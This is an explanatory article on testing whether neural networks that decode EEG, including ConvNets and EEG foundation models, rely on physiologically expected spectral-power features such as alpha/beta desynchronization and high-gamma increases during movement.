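# Checking whether a neural network's learned features match known physiology: spectral power in brain-signal decoding

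## Brain rhythms, spectral power and networks trained on raw EEG

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Neurologists use it to diagnose epilepsy, and sleep researchers use it to tell the stages of sleep apart. It is also common in brain-computer interfaces, which turn brain activity into commands and have let people with severe paralysis communicate and draw pictures. In an EEG-based interface, a program called a decoder takes in a stretch of EEG and returns a label, such as "left hand" or "right hand".

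Many decoders are now neural networks that take in raw voltages and learn from labelled examples which properties of the signal predict the label. Physiologists have known for decades that certain EEG rhythms weaken over certain parts of the scalp when a person moves. Researchers can therefore check whether a network trained to decode movement depends on those rhythms or on something else that predicts the label.

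### What an electrode records

An EEG electrode measures the difference in electric potential between its spot on the scalp and a reference electrode, in microvolts (µV), hundreds of times a second. The potential comes mostly from currents in the cortex. One neuron's current is far too weak to detect through the skull, but when many thousands of neighbouring neurons receive input at the same time, their currents add up to a measurable signal.

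Brain tissue, fluid, skull and skin all conduct electricity, so the field of each such source spreads across much of the scalp. This spread is volume conduction, and because of it every electrode records a weighted sum of many sources:

$$x_e(t) = \sum_k a_{ek}\, s_k(t) + n_e(t)$$

Here $x_e$ is the voltage at electrode $e$, $s_k$ is the activity of source $k$, $a_{ek}$ is how strongly that source reaches the electrode, and $n_e$ is noise. An electrode directly above the hand area of the motor cortex therefore also records rhythms from the visual cortex at the back of the head, and voltages from the eyes and scalp muscles. These other signals are often larger than the signal of interest.

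A decoder can undo part of the mixing with a spatial filter, a weighted sum of electrodes whose weights make unwanted sources cancel. Schirrmeister, Springenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Deep learning with convolutional neural networks for EEG decoding and visualization*, gave their networks filters near the input that span all the electrodes, rather than small local patches as in an image network. They reasoned that every relevant source shows up all over the scalp.

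### Amplitude, phase and power

A Fourier transform rewrites a stretch of signal as a sum of sinusoids. For $N$ samples $x[0], \dots, x[N-1]$ it yields one complex number per frequency, and from that number an amplitude and a phase:

$$X_m = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x[n]\, e^{-2\pi i mn/N}, \qquad A_m = \sqrt{\mathrm{Re}(X_m)^2 + \mathrm{Im}(X_m)^2}, \qquad \tan\varphi_m = \frac{\mathrm{Im}(X_m)}{\mathrm{Re}(X_m)}$$

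The amplitude $A_m$ is the size of the oscillation at the $m$-th frequency, up to a scaling constant, and the phase $\varphi_m$ is the point in its cycle at which it starts. Together, the amplitudes and phases determine the signal completely. The phases are needed because a sharp spike and a stretch of noise can have the same amplitudes and differ only in how their phases line up.

Power is proportional to the square of amplitude. A sinusoid of amplitude $a$ has an average power of $a^2/2$, and band power is the total power over a range of frequencies. To follow a rhythm over time, researchers filter the signal to one band and trace its envelope, the smooth curve that runs along the peaks of the oscillation. The squared envelope, averaged over a window, measures band power in that window. Filtered EEG has a mean of about zero, so its power is about equal to its variance, a fact that several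 decoders use.

A plot of EEG power against frequency slopes steeply downward, with a few bumps. Lin, Wu and Jung (2026), in *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models*, describe the usual way of separating this spectrum into a smooth aperiodic component, which falls as $1/f^{\chi}$, and narrow peaks on top of it, which are the rhythms. The peaks tend to change with what a person is doing at the moment. The aperiodic component differs between people and reflects properties that change more slowly, including the balance of excitation and inhibition in the cortex.

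Band power combines the power of the rhythm and the background, so a change in band power is not always a change in the rhythm. In an invented example, a person at rest has a 10 Hz rhythm with an amplitude of 4 µV, and so a power of $4^2/2 = 8$ µV². The background adds 4 µV² in the same band, which makes band power 12 µV². When the person moves, the rhythm's amplitude halves to 2 µV. Its power drops to a quarter, 2 µV², but band power only halves, to 6 µV². Another person with a 2 µV rhythm and a background of 10 µV² would have a band power of 12 µV², the same as the first person at rest.

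### What movement does to the spectrum

The two rhythms most relevant to movement are alpha (roughly 7–13 Hz) and beta (roughly 13–30 Hz). Both are strong over the motor cortex while a person sits still and weaken when the person moves or imagines moving. Physiologists call this drop event-related desynchronization, because a large rhythm at the scalp requires many neurons to be active in synchrony, and a smaller one suggests that they have become less synchronized.

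The location of the drop depends on which body part moves, because each side of the brain controls the opposite hand and the foot area lies near the top of the head. Schirrmeister and colleagues confirmed this pattern in their recordings before they looked at any network. During hand movements, alpha power fell over the central region on both sides, more strongly on the side opposite the moving hand. During foot movements, it fell around the top of the head.

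In the same recordings, power between 71 and 91 Hz rose over similar locations. A longer preprint of the study, Schirrmeister, Springenberg and colleagues' *Deep learning with convolutional neural networks for brain mapping and decoding* (2018), gives the usual range of this high-gamma increase as about 60 to above 100 Hz. This increase is harder to record than the alpha drop because EEG power is already low at those frequencies, and muscle activity and electrical interference overlap with them.

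### FBCSP, a decoder that receives band power by design

Filter bank common spatial patterns (FBCSP) was for years the standard way to decode movement from EEG. It won the competition that produced one of the two datasets below. It works in six steps.

1. A bank of filters splits the recording into overlapping frequency bands. Schirrmeister and colleagues used bands 6 Hz wide at low frequencies and 8 Hz wide above about 10 Hz.
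2. The program cuts the recording into trials, one for each movement.
3. In each band, the common spatial patterns algorithm computes spatial filters whose output varies a lot during one class of movement and little during another. If $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the covariance matrices of the electrodes in the two classes, it looks for weights $w$ that make the ratio $w^\top C_1 w \,/\, w^\top C_2 w$ very large or very small.
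4. The program applies these filters, which turns each trial into a handful of new signals per band.
5. It computes the variance of each new signal over the trial and takes the logarithm.
6. A linear classifier assigns a label from the resulting list of numbers. With four classes there is one classifier for each of the six pairs, and the class with the highest summed output wins.

The variance of a band-limited signal is its band power, so the classifier receives only log band power. Phase and the order of events within the trial are lost after the fifth step. We therefore know what kind of information FBCSP uses, but not which bands and weights it will select. This makes it a good reference for networks whose features are unknown.

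### The shallow and the deep ConvNet

A convolutional neural network, or ConvNet, slides small filters along its input, passes the results through a nonlinear function and pools neighbouring values, and it may repeat this over several layers. Training adjusts all the weights to raise the probability of the correct label, so a ConvNet learns its features and classifier at the same time, whereas FBCSP fixes its features first and then fits a classifier. Schirrmeister and colleagues compared several designs, two of which are relevant here.

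The shallow ConvNet is modelled on FBCSP. Its first layer filters each electrode's signal over time with kernels of 25 samples. At the sampling rate of 250 Hz, each kernel spans 100 ms, or one full cycle of a 10 Hz rhythm. The second layer applies spatial filters across the electrodes. The network then squares the result, averages it over windows of 75 samples, takes the logarithm and classifies.

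To see why this amounts to band power, suppose that the two filtering layers have isolated a single rhythm $s(t) = a\cos(2\pi f t + \varphi)$. Squaring gives

$$s(t)^2 = \frac{a^2}{2} + \frac{a^2}{2}\cos(4\pi f t + 2\varphi)$$

The first term is the rhythm's power. The second oscillates at twice the original frequency and averages to zero over whole cycles. A window of 75 samples lasts 0.3 seconds, or three cycles at 10 Hz, so the average is $a^2/2$ and does not depend on the phase $\varphi$. Taking the logarithm gives $2\log a - \log 2$, the same kind of number that FBCSP's classifier receives. Training determines which frequencies and electrodes the network uses, but for almost any selection, the classifier receives log power. Unlike FBCSP, the shallow ConvNet has several averaging windows per trial, so it can also follow how band power rises and falls during the movement.

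The deep ConvNet has no such arithmetic built in. It starts with the same two kinds of filter, over time (now with kernels of 10 samples) and over electrodes, but the rest of its design is a generic one from image recognition. The first block ends with max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each window. Three more blocks of convolution and max pooling follow, and then a classification layer. The deep network applies an exponential linear unit where the shallow one squares. This function leaves positive values unchanged and compresses negative ones into the range between −1 and 0. After this step, a rhythm's average still grows with its amplitude, but less steeply than after squaring.

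Its pooling windows are also only 3 samples (12 ms) long, about an eighth of an alpha cycle. No single layer near the input can average over enough time to estimate power. The network could still estimate power using several layers, for instance by learning several phase-shifted copies of one filter, keeping the positive part of each and summing them over longer stretches in later layers. But the design doesn't force it to, and the same layers could equally well detect the shape or timing of a slow wave.

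A generic network seems to need many examples before it can extract band power. Schirrmeister and colleagues cautiously drew this conclusion from an experiment in which they cut each trial into 625 overlapping windows of about two seconds, each shifted by one sample and labeled with the trial's label. Shifting a window changes a rhythm's phase but hardly changes its power. Training on these windows clearly raised the deep network's accuracy on recordings without the frequencies below 4 Hz, where band power is probably most of the usable information. It made no significant difference for the shallow network. The deep network also fell significantly behind FBCSP when the researchers removed batch normalization, dropout and exponential linear units, which were recent techniques at the time, but the shallow network did not.

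### Two datasets and three similar scores

BCI Competition IV dataset 2a is a public benchmark recorded from nine people, each wearing 22 EEG electrodes. Each person completed two sessions of 288 four-second trials, and in each trial imagined moving the left hand, the right hand, the feet or the tongue. Researchers train decoders on one session and test them on the other.

Schirrmeister and colleagues recorded the High-Gamma Dataset in an electromagnetically shielded room with low-noise amplifiers to keep activity above 60 Hz detectable. Participants followed arrows on a screen and physically tapped the fingers of their left or right hand, clenched their toes or rested, for roughly 1,000 four-second trials per person. The cap had 128 electrodes, and the decoders received data from the 44 that covered the motor cortex.

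The preprint's supplement gives the number of people in this dataset as 20, but this should be corrected to 14, which fits the published results. Averaging nine people at 68.0% with 14 at 91.2% gives 82.1%, the combined figure for FBCSP in the published article. With 20 people instead of 14, the average would be 84.0%. FBCSP also misclassified 198 test trials in all. At about 160 test trials per person, that is an error rate of 8.8% for 14 people, which matches the 91.2% accuracy, but only 6.2% for 20.

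The accuracies are the same in both versions. The table gives them as percentages for four-way classification, where chance accuracy is 25%. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from FBCSP (P < 0.05).

| Dataset | Frequencies | FBCSP | Deep ConvNet | Shallow ConvNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCI Competition IV 2a | 0–38 Hz | 68.0 | 70.9 | 73.7* |
| BCI Competition IV 2a | 4–38 Hz | 67.8 | 70.1 | 71.9 |
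| High-Gamma | 0–125 Hz | 91.2 | 92.5 | 89.3 |
| High-Gamma | 4–125 Hz | 90.9 | 91.4 | 93.9* |
| Both together | from 0 Hz | 82.1 | 84.0* | 83.2 |
| Both together | from 4 Hz | 81.9 | 83.1 | 85.3* |

Some rows start at 4 Hz because a decoder could guess the label from eye movements, which produce most of their power at very low frequencies. The ConvNets score slightly higher than FBCSP in most rows, but the largest gap is under six points, far smaller than the difference between the two datasets. Results were similar on two further datasets. On one, which mixed imagined movements with mental rotation and word generation, FBCSP scored 71.2%, the deep network 72.2% and the shallow one 67.7%.

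### EEG foundation models

Schirrmeister and colleagues trained a separate network for each person. An EEG foundation model is a much larger network that is first trained on unlabelled recordings from many people, usually to fill in hidden parts of the signal, and then adapted to particular tasks. Five such models recur in the research on physiological checks. All five cut each channel into short pieces, turn each piece into a vector, and pass the vectors to a transformer, the architecture behind large language models. They differ in how much precomputed spectral information they receive.

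*BIOT* (Yang, Westover and Sun, 2023) applies a Fourier transform to each piece of the signal and keeps only the energy at each frequency, discarding the phase within each piece. *CBraMod* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) runs a convolution over the raw piece, computes its energy spectrum separately, and adds the two resulting vectors. *CSBrain* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also combines convolution and spectrum, then merges the features within time windows and within anatomical regions of the scalp.

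LaBraM gets spectral information through its training target. In *Large Brain Model for Learning Generic Representations with Tremendous EEG Data*, Jiang, Zhao and Lu (2024) feed the model one-second pieces of raw voltage and train it to predict a code for each hidden piece. A separate network has already been trained to produce codes from which a piece's Fourier amplitudes and phases can be reconstructed. The researchers chose this target after training with the raw signal as the target failed to converge.

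REVE takes raw EEG as input, with no spectrum. *Spectral Considerations on Unsupervised Time-domain EEG Representation Learning with Deep Networks* (2026) explains that the model applies a linear projection to each piece of the signal and combines the result with the electrode's three-dimensional position and the piece's place in time. REVE's developers pretrained it on more than 60,000 hours of EEG from 25,000 people, the largest such effort to date according to *Beyond Accuracy* (2026). LaBraM had about 2,500 hours and CBraMod about 9,000.

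The models also get electrode locations in different ways. *Probing Spatial and Spectral Grounding in EEG Foundation Models* (Avramidis, Tashev and Emmanouilidou, 2026) lists them: BIOT uses a learned label for each channel slot, LaBraM uses electrode names, CSBrain uses scalp regions, REVE uses coordinates, and CBraMod uses only the order in which the channels arrive. A response to spectral power in BIOT would be unsurprising, because the model has little else to respond to. REVE would have had to learn such a response, as the deep ConvNet did.

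### Why equal accuracy leaves the question open

Similar scores do not show that the ConvNets learned to compute what FBCSP computes. On the full-bandwidth High-Gamma data, the three decoders scored within about three points of one another but made different mistakes. FBCSP confused the left hand with the feet in 28 trials, compared with 3 for the shallow network. The shallow network confused feet with rest more often, in 73 trials compared with 42 for FBCSP.

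Schirrmeister and colleagues also found significant differences between the deep network's pattern of errors and those of the other two decoders, and took them as a hint that it used different features. The hint is weak because only two of the table's entries differed significantly between the deep network and FBCSP, and in a table of at least sixteen entries, chance alone would produce about one. Two classifiers can also make different mistakes with the same features if they draw the boundary between classes in different places.

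Identical mistakes would not prove that two decoders use the same features either, because many things in a recording change together when a person moves. Alpha and beta power fall, high gamma rises, slow voltage shifts appear, and the eyes may drift toward an arrow that points left on every left-hand trial. A decoder could get some of its accuracy from any of these. Accuracy alone doesn't show which ones a network uses. When trained on data with frequencies below 4 Hz filtered out, the deep network still reached 91.4% on the High-Gamma data, against 92.5% with them included. Low frequencies are evidently not needed for the task, but a network trained on the full range may still rely on them.

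The ambiguity is worse for clinical labels. Lin and colleagues point out that a good score on unseen people could reflect a real marker of the disease, stable personal traits that happen to go with the diagnosis in that group of patients, or a mix of both. Avramidis and colleagues add that a network can encode a signal property in its internal activity without using it for its predictions, so encoding and use have to be tested separately. Schirrmeister and colleagues built a tool for each test for the deep ConvNet. Their correlation map tests encoding by relating band power at each electrode to the activity of the network's units, and their perturbation map tests use by measuring how the output responds to changes in the input amplitudes.

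## Stating what physiology predicts and what would count as agreement

A comparison with physiology is only a test if the researcher writes down the prediction before looking at the network. Four classes and three frequency bands make twelve scalp maps, and the literature on EEG rhythms is so large that some published finding will fit almost any bright spot. Schirrmeister and colleagues looked for band power in their networks because they had clear expectations about it from decades of research on movement. A usable prediction specifies the band in hertz, the place on the scalp, the direction of change and what the change is measured against. The last is needed because "alpha falls" can mean that alpha drops below its level at rest or that it is lower than in the other classes.

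### What the literature supports for each movement

The prediction for the hands has the firmest support. In *Mu rhythm (de)synchronization and EEG single-trial classification of different motor imagery tasks*, Pfurtscheller, Brunner and colleagues (2006) recorded nine people who imagined moving the left hand, the right hand, the feet or the tongue. During imagined hand movement, alpha power over the hand areas fell in all nine, more strongly on the side opposite the hand. The paper's summary table prints identical values for three pairs of participants, probably because of a copying error, so the per-person results deserve some caution. The standard electrode C3 lies above the left hemisphere's hand area, C4 above the right hemisphere's, and Cz at the top of the head. *Modulation of event-related desynchronization in robot-assisted hand performance* reports the same pattern for imagined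 movement, with alpha falling at C3 for the right hand and at C4 for the left.

Beta power behaves similarly. In *Localizing Movement-Related Primary Sensorimotor Cortices with Multi-Band EEG Frequency Changes*, Kuo, Luu and colleagues (2014) had five people press a button with the left or right thumb and estimated where in the cortex each change arose. The beta decrease was the most robust effect. It appeared in all five people and came from the hand area, where functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen, also showed activity. Beta usually rebounds 300 to 1,000 ms after a brief movement begins, so averaging over a window that covers both the drop and the rebound could hide the effect. This is less likely in the High-Gamma Dataset, where people kept moving for the full four seconds.

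The evidence is weaker for the feet. The foot area lies on the inner surfaces of the two hemispheres, where they face each other, so its activity is harder to detect from the scalp. Pfurtscheller and colleagues found an alpha decrease around Cz in most participants but not all. In most participants, alpha over the hand areas rose when they imagined moving their feet or tongue, perhaps because the hand area is at rest when attention is elsewhere. The decrease at C3 and C4 was weakest for the feet in *Optimization of Task Allocation for Collaborative Brain–Computer Interface Based on Motor Imagery*, which covers 19 people and six imagined tasks.

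Zhao, Marino and colleagues (2019), in *Hand, foot and lip representations in primary sensorimotor cortex*, studied real movements of the right hand, right foot and lips in 16 people. The beta decrease for the foot peaked near the foot area, as fMRI studies would suggest, but the alpha decrease peaked far from it. An off-centre alpha map should therefore count less against a network for the feet than for the hands.

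High gamma power should rise where alpha and beta power fall, but over a smaller area. In the review *Neural synchrony within the motor system* (2012), van Wijk, Beek and Daffertshofer describe gamma bursts that occur only on the side of the brain opposite the movement, at a location that depends on the body part. Electrodes implanted under the skull show the pattern most clearly. In the 14 people with such electrodes in *Human Motor Cortical Activity Is Selectively Phase-Entrained on Underlying Rhythms*, beta power fell over much of the sensorimotor cortex, while an increase across the whole spectrum was confined to the sites of the moving finger. According to *Behavioral and Neural Variability of Naturalistic Arm Movements*, the pattern also holds outside controlled experiments, with power falling at about 4–30 Hz and rising at about 50–120 Hz.

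The increase is harder to detect from the scalp. Smith, Weaver and colleagues (2014), in *Non-invasive detection of high gamma band activity during motor imagery*, asked ten people to imagine tapping their fingers. They found a significant increase between 70 and 100 Hz in nine people for the right hand and in eight for the left, mostly over the opposite sensorimotor cortex. The exact locations varied too much between people for the individual maps to average into a coherent group map. Smith and colleagues also cite magnetic recordings in which real arm and leg movements raised power around 70–80 Hz.

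The gamma prediction has two limits. First, the evidence conflicts between 30 and 50 Hz. Zhao and colleagues found a decrease in power during movement, whereas earlier studies found an increase around 40 Hz, so it's safer to make no prediction for that range. Second, *Movement-Related Sensorimotor High-Gamma Activity Mainly Represents Somatosensory Feedback* (Ryun, Kim and colleagues, 2017) attributes most of the high-gamma rise during real movement to sensations from the moving limb. A network that responds to this rise is responding to brain activity, but perhaps to activity that a paralysed user would not produce.

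The table collects these predictions. For the movements, the change is relative to rest.

| Class | Band | Location | Change | Main support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left hand | Alpha, beta (7–30 Hz) | Both hand areas, more strongly at C4 | Decrease | Pfurtscheller and colleagues; Kuo and colleagues |
| Left hand | High gamma (60–100 Hz) | Around C4 | Increase | Smith and colleagues |
| Right hand | Alpha, beta | Both hand areas, more strongly at C3 | Decrease | Pfurtscheller and colleagues; Zhao and colleagues |
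| Right hand | High gamma | Around C3 | Increase | Smith and colleagues |
| Feet | Alpha, beta | Around Cz | Decrease, missing in some people | Pfurtscheller and colleagues for alpha; Zhao and colleagues for beta |
| Feet | High gamma | Around Cz | Increase | Magnetic recordings cited by Smith and colleagues |
| Rest | Alpha, beta | C3, Cz and C4 | Higher than during movement | *Behavioral and Neural Variability of Naturalistic Arm Movements* |
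| Rest | High gamma | C3, Cz and C4 | Lower than during movement | *Human Motor Cortical Activity Is Selectively Phase-Entrained on Underlying Rhythms* |

### Checking the recordings before the network

A network can learn these changes only if its training data contains them. Schirrmeister and colleagues checked for them with an envelope-class correlation map, which is computed without a network. They filtered each electrode's signal to one band, squared the envelope of the filtered signal, and averaged the squared values over a moving window of about two seconds. For each class, they built a second series equal to 1 during trials of that class and 0 during other trials. They then correlated the two series, which gave one number per electrode, band and class.

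For a series of ones and zeros, the correlation has a simple form:

$$r = \frac{\bar{P}_{\text{class}} - \bar{P}_{\text{others}}}{\sigma_P}\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

Here $\bar{P}_{\text{class}}$ is the mean band power during the class, $\bar{P}_{\text{others}}$ is the mean during the other classes, $\sigma_P$ is the standard deviation of band power over the whole recording, and $p$ is the share of time that belongs to the class. With four equally common classes, the square root is 0.43.

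The formula compares each class with the average of the other three, whereas physiologists usually compare a movement with the rest period just before it, and the two comparisons can differ in sign. In an invented example, mean alpha power at C3 is 12 µV² at rest, 10 during foot movement, 8 for the left hand and 6 for the right hand, with a standard deviation of 8. Power for the right hand is 4 µV² below the average of the other classes, which gives a correlation of −0.22. Power for the feet is 1.3 µV² above the average of the others, which gives a correlation of +0.07, even though foot movement lowered alpha from its resting level. A researcher who had predicted a decrease at C3 for the feet would wrongly record a mismatch. Researchers therefore need to convert the predictions in the table to the comparison used in the map.

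In the High-Gamma Dataset, these maps showed the expected alpha decreases and high-gamma increases for the hands and feet. Schirrmeister and colleagues scaled the colours separately for each band, so equally dark patches in the alpha and gamma maps do not mean equally strong correlations.

This map helps to interpret a later mismatch. If a network's map differs from the table but agrees with the recordings, the participants were unusual and the network probably learned what was there. For instance, one of Pfurtscheller and colleagues' participants had alpha decreases at all the central electrodes in all four tasks. A network trained on that person's recordings would have little basis for treating the feet differently from the hands. It is more suspicious if the network's map matches the table in a band where the recordings contain no such effect, because the method that produced the map may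 be at fault.

### Consensus and contested markers

For tasks other than movement, the literature often gives less to compare learned features with. Lin and colleagues dealt with this when they audited how strongly foundation models encode a person's identity. Before training any model, they sorted four datasets by whether earlier peer-reviewed work had established an EEG marker that replicates across people.

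Two datasets met this criterion. Mental arithmetic changes theta power (roughly 4–8 Hz) over the middle of the forehead and alpha power towards the back of the head. In Alzheimer's disease, the alpha rhythm at the back of the head slows and weakens, and an expert panel has endorsed this change as a candidate marker. Researchers agree only on the alpha peak and still dispute whether the aperiodic component also changes in Alzheimer's disease.

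The other two datasets concerned sleep deprivation and chronic stress. Lin and colleagues found no established marker for sleep deprivation. The candidate marker for stress is frontal alpha asymmetry, a difference in alpha power between the left and right frontal electrodes. Researchers have also proposed it as a marker of depression, but Lin and colleagues class it as contested for both stress and depression.

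Suppose a network trained to detect depression responds to frontal alpha asymmetry. It may have found a real marker, or only a chance difference between the patients and controls in one dataset. Some earlier positive findings may have come from such chance differences too. We can't tell which from the match, because it is doubtful that the asymmetry is a reliable marker of depression. A mismatch would be just as uninformative, since a network that ignores an unreliable marker may be working correctly.

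### Plausible and faithful explanations

In research on explainable AI, an explanation is plausible if experts find it sensible, and faithful if it describes what the network computes. Comparing a network's map with a table of predictions is a disciplined way to judge plausibility.

The envelope-class map shows that an explanation of a network can be plausible but wrong. To an EEG expert, the map would look like a sensible picture of how a decoder tells hands from feet, but it was made without using any network, and it would be wrong as an explanation of a network that decodes eye movements.

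Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that expert judgement alone cannot validate an explanation. Experts may reject a correct explanation because the network depends on a pattern that nobody has described yet, or accept an incorrect one and adjust their beliefs to fit it. With a contested marker such as frontal alpha asymmetry, this could become circular. If a paper reports that a network matches the marker, other researchers may count the paper as evidence for the marker, then give the next network more credit for matching it.

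The most common test of faithfulness removes the features that an explanation ranks highly and checks whether accuracy drops. Haufe and colleagues point out that accuracy also drops when the removed feature carries no information about the label and only helps the network cancel noise. A drop is therefore good evidence that the network used the feature, but not that the feature reflects the movement.

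### Grades of agreement

"The network learned the expected features" can mean several things, some much easier to establish than others. The table lists seven grades of agreement for the right hand and, for each, something that could still be wrong.

| Grade | What the researcher finds | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right band | The network's response peaks in the alpha and beta ranges | The alpha may come from the visual cortex |
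| Right location | The response is strongest around C3 and C4 | The rhythm there may be irrelevant to which hand moves |
| Right sign | Lower alpha at C3 goes with a higher output for "right hand" | The network may only be separating movement from rest |
| Right class | The pattern switches sides for the left hand and moves to Cz for the feet | The network's output may not depend on it |
| Encoded | Band power can be read from the network's internal activity, more accurately than before training | Later layers may ignore it |
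| Used | Changing band power changes the output | The network may depend more on eye movements |
| Used in preference to rivals | Changing band power affects the output more than changing eye, muscle or slow-voltage signals does | There may be a rival that nobody tested |

Band, location, sign and class describe how closely a map resembles the prediction. Encoding, use and preference describe the feature's role in the network. These two kinds of evidence are partly independent, since a network can use alpha power at an unexpected location.

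The type of map also limits which grades of agreement researchers can establish. Schirrmeister and colleagues' correlation map averages the absolute correlations of many units, which discards the sign and pools the classes. Even a correlation map that looks perfect can therefore establish only the band, the location and the encoding. Their perturbation map keeps the sign and has a separate panel for each class, so researchers can apply a stricter standard to it.

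### Scoring two maps

Most published comparisons of scalp maps are by eye. A number is better, and the simplest is the spatial correlation. If $u_e$ is the network's value at electrode $e$ and $v_e$ is the predicted value, then

$$r = \frac{\sum_e (u_e-\bar{u})(v_e-\bar{v})}{\sqrt{\sum_e (u_e-\bar{u})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_e (v_e-\bar{v})^2}}$$

A score of 1 means the maps have the same shape, whatever their units, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The score ignores the overall level, so a map that is positive everywhere can match a map that is negative everywhere. Researchers who care about the sign at each electrode have to check it separately.

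Deciding which scores count as high is harder. The usual significance test assumes that electrodes vary independently. Under that assumption, two unrelated maps with 128 electrodes would correlate beyond ±0.17 only about one time in twenty. But volume conduction makes neighbouring electrodes record nearly the same signals, so scalp maps are smooth, and two smooth maps often correlate by chance. If the 128 electrodes carried only as much independent information as ten would, the threshold would rise to about ±0.63. A correlation of 0.5 would then not be significant, although the usual test would rate it as highly significant.

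Smith and colleagues tested whether their high-gamma maps agreed with fMRI maps of the same people. They grouped the active areas in each map into clusters and measured how far the fMRI clusters lay from the nearest EEG clusters. Then they placed the same number of fMRI clusters, with the same sizes, at random on the cortex, 1,000 times for each person and hand, and counted how often the random clusters matched the EEG clusters as well as the real ones did.

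The distances alone would have been misleading. In one participant, the maps for the left hand were 18 mm apart, and almost no random arrangement was as close. The maps for the right hand were only 12 mm apart, but 44% of random arrangements were at least as close. Smith and colleagues explain that when fMRI activity is scattered across the cortex, some of it will fall near an EEG cluster by chance. The chance probabilities ranged from below 0.001 to 0.84, and seven of the ten participants had a significant match for at least one hand.

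A suitable null for a network keeps the smoothness of the maps but removes the relationship under test. One option is to shuffle the labels of whole trials, train new networks on the shuffled data and score their maps in the same way. Any agreement that remains comes from the electrode layout, volume conduction and the network's design. Shuffling single time points would make the null far too easy to exceed, because neighbouring points are nearly identical.

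Beating this null shows that the network's map reflects something related to the labels, but not that it reflects brain rhythms. Shuffling the labels also breaks their link with eye movements and muscle tension, so a network that decodes gaze can beat the null if people look left on every left-hand trial.

It also helps to score each map against the predictions for the wrong classes. Zhao and colleagues found that maps of different movements in the same band resembled one another more than maps of the same movement in different bands. A network's alpha map for the right hand may therefore correlate well with the right-hand prediction mainly because both are alpha maps. The map should count as matching the class only if it fits that prediction clearly better than the predictions for the left hand and the feet. Some researchers score attribution maps by their similarity to the EEG itself, and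 that score needs a null for the same reasons.

### What a match is worth

Even a match that beats its null may be weak evidence, because its value depends on how often the alternatives would produce the same match. Let $R$ stand for "the network uses the brain rhythm", $C$ for "the network uses a confound" and $M$ for "the map matches the prediction". If $R$ and $C$ are the only two possibilities, Bayes' rule gives

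$$P(R \mid M) = \frac{P(M \mid R)\,P(R)}{P(M \mid R)\,P(R) + P(M \mid C)\,P(C)}$$

Suppose that, before the check, the network is equally likely to be using the rhythm or the confound, and that a network using the rhythm would match the prediction 90% of the time. If a network using the confound would match 60% of the time, a match raises the probability that the network uses the rhythm from 50% to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30), or 60%. If a network using the confound would match only 10% of the time, a match raises that probability to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), or 90%.

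In the weaker case, a mismatch is more informative than a match. A network using the rhythm would fail to match 10% of the time and one using the confound 40% of the time, so a mismatch lowers the probability that the network uses the rhythm from 50% to 20%. That is the main reason the prediction is still worth checking.

Collecting more matches of the same quality raises confidence slowly. Each one multiplies the odds by 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, so raising the probability from 50% to above 90% would take six independent matches. Matches in alpha and beta are not independent, because power in both bands falls at similar places during the same movements.

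A more specific prediction provides a stronger test. Tense muscles can easily raise power between 70 and 100 Hz somewhere on the scalp, so a confound would often satisfy the prediction that "high gamma increases during movement". Muscles are less likely to produce an increase at C3 for the right hand, at C4 for the left and at Cz for the feet. This full pattern is less likely under both explanations, because people differ and the foot effect is sometimes missing. But if the rhythm would produce it only 60% of the time and the confound 10% of the time, a match raises the probability of the rhythm explanation from 50% to 86%.

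These percentages are invented, and in practice the rate for the confound is the hardest to know. Researchers can estimate it by adding a known confound to recordings that lack the brain effect, training networks on them and counting how often their maps match. The calculation also assumes that the two explanations are exclusive, but a network can use a brain rhythm and an eye movement at the same time. In that case, it is more useful to measure how much of the network's output depends on each.

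## Measuring whether band power is encoded inside the network

The first layer of most EEG ConvNets filters each electrode's signal over time, so its weights are the simplest place to look for a rhythm. A Fourier transform of a filter's weights gives its frequency response $H(f)$, the factor by which the filter strengthens or weakens each frequency. If the input has power $S(f)$ at frequency $f$, the output has power

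$$S_{\text{out}}(f) = |H(f)|^2\, S(f)$$

A filter whose response peaks at 10 Hz passes alpha and weakens other frequencies. The output also depends on the input's spectrum. EEG power falls steeply with frequency, so a filter with equal gain at all frequencies still outputs mostly slow waves.

### Reading first-layer filters

Hong, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Deep learning-based electroencephalic diagnosis of tinnitus symptom*, examined the filters of a network trained to detect tinnitus, the perception of a sound that has no external source. Eleven patients and 11 controls listened for rare tones among common ones. The network was EEGNet, a compact ConvNet, with eight first-layer filters that each spanned half a second. On average over 11 training runs, the filters responded most strongly in the alpha range. Alpha power in the recordings also differed between the groups, averaging 1.2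 µV² in the patients and 4.5 µV² in the controls just before the rare tones. Hong and colleagues concluded that alpha was the most decisive feature.

Another result in the same study makes this less certain. Hong and colleagues also trained a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, on a single electrode near the back of the head. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The classifier scored 0.759 with only the alpha band and 0.73 with everything except the alpha band, and the difference was not significant. Other frequencies evidently carry information about the diagnosis, and EEGNet may have used them too. EEGNet scored 0.886 when trained on alpha alone, which shows that alpha is enough for a good score, but a network that receives all frequencies may still depend on others.

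A filter's response describes what the first layer passes on, but later layers may not use it. The weights are also hard to interpret because they can reflect noise in the input as well as the input's relation to the classes (Hartmann, Schirrmeister and Ball, 2017, *Hierarchical internal representation of spectral features in deep convolutional networks*). Beyond the first layers, filters act on the outputs of earlier filters, so their weights no longer correspond directly to the EEG.

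Filters also vary from one training run to the next. In *Identifying EEG Biomarkers of Depression with Novel Explainable Deep Learning Architectures*, Ellis, Lapera Sancho and colleagues (2024) used recordings from 30 people with depression and 28 without. They trained each of two new architectures 50 times on different splits of the data. This gave 1,000 first-layer filters per architecture, which they sorted into three clusters by spectrum. Filters in the cluster with the most beta power tended to respond more strongly to the patients' recordings, but at any one electrode the difference was significant in at most 36% of the runs, so someone who trained a single network could easily have missed it.

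Even in the significant runs, one unusual person could have produced the difference. Each test set contained about six people, and the significance test counted overlapping 30-second windows as separate observations.

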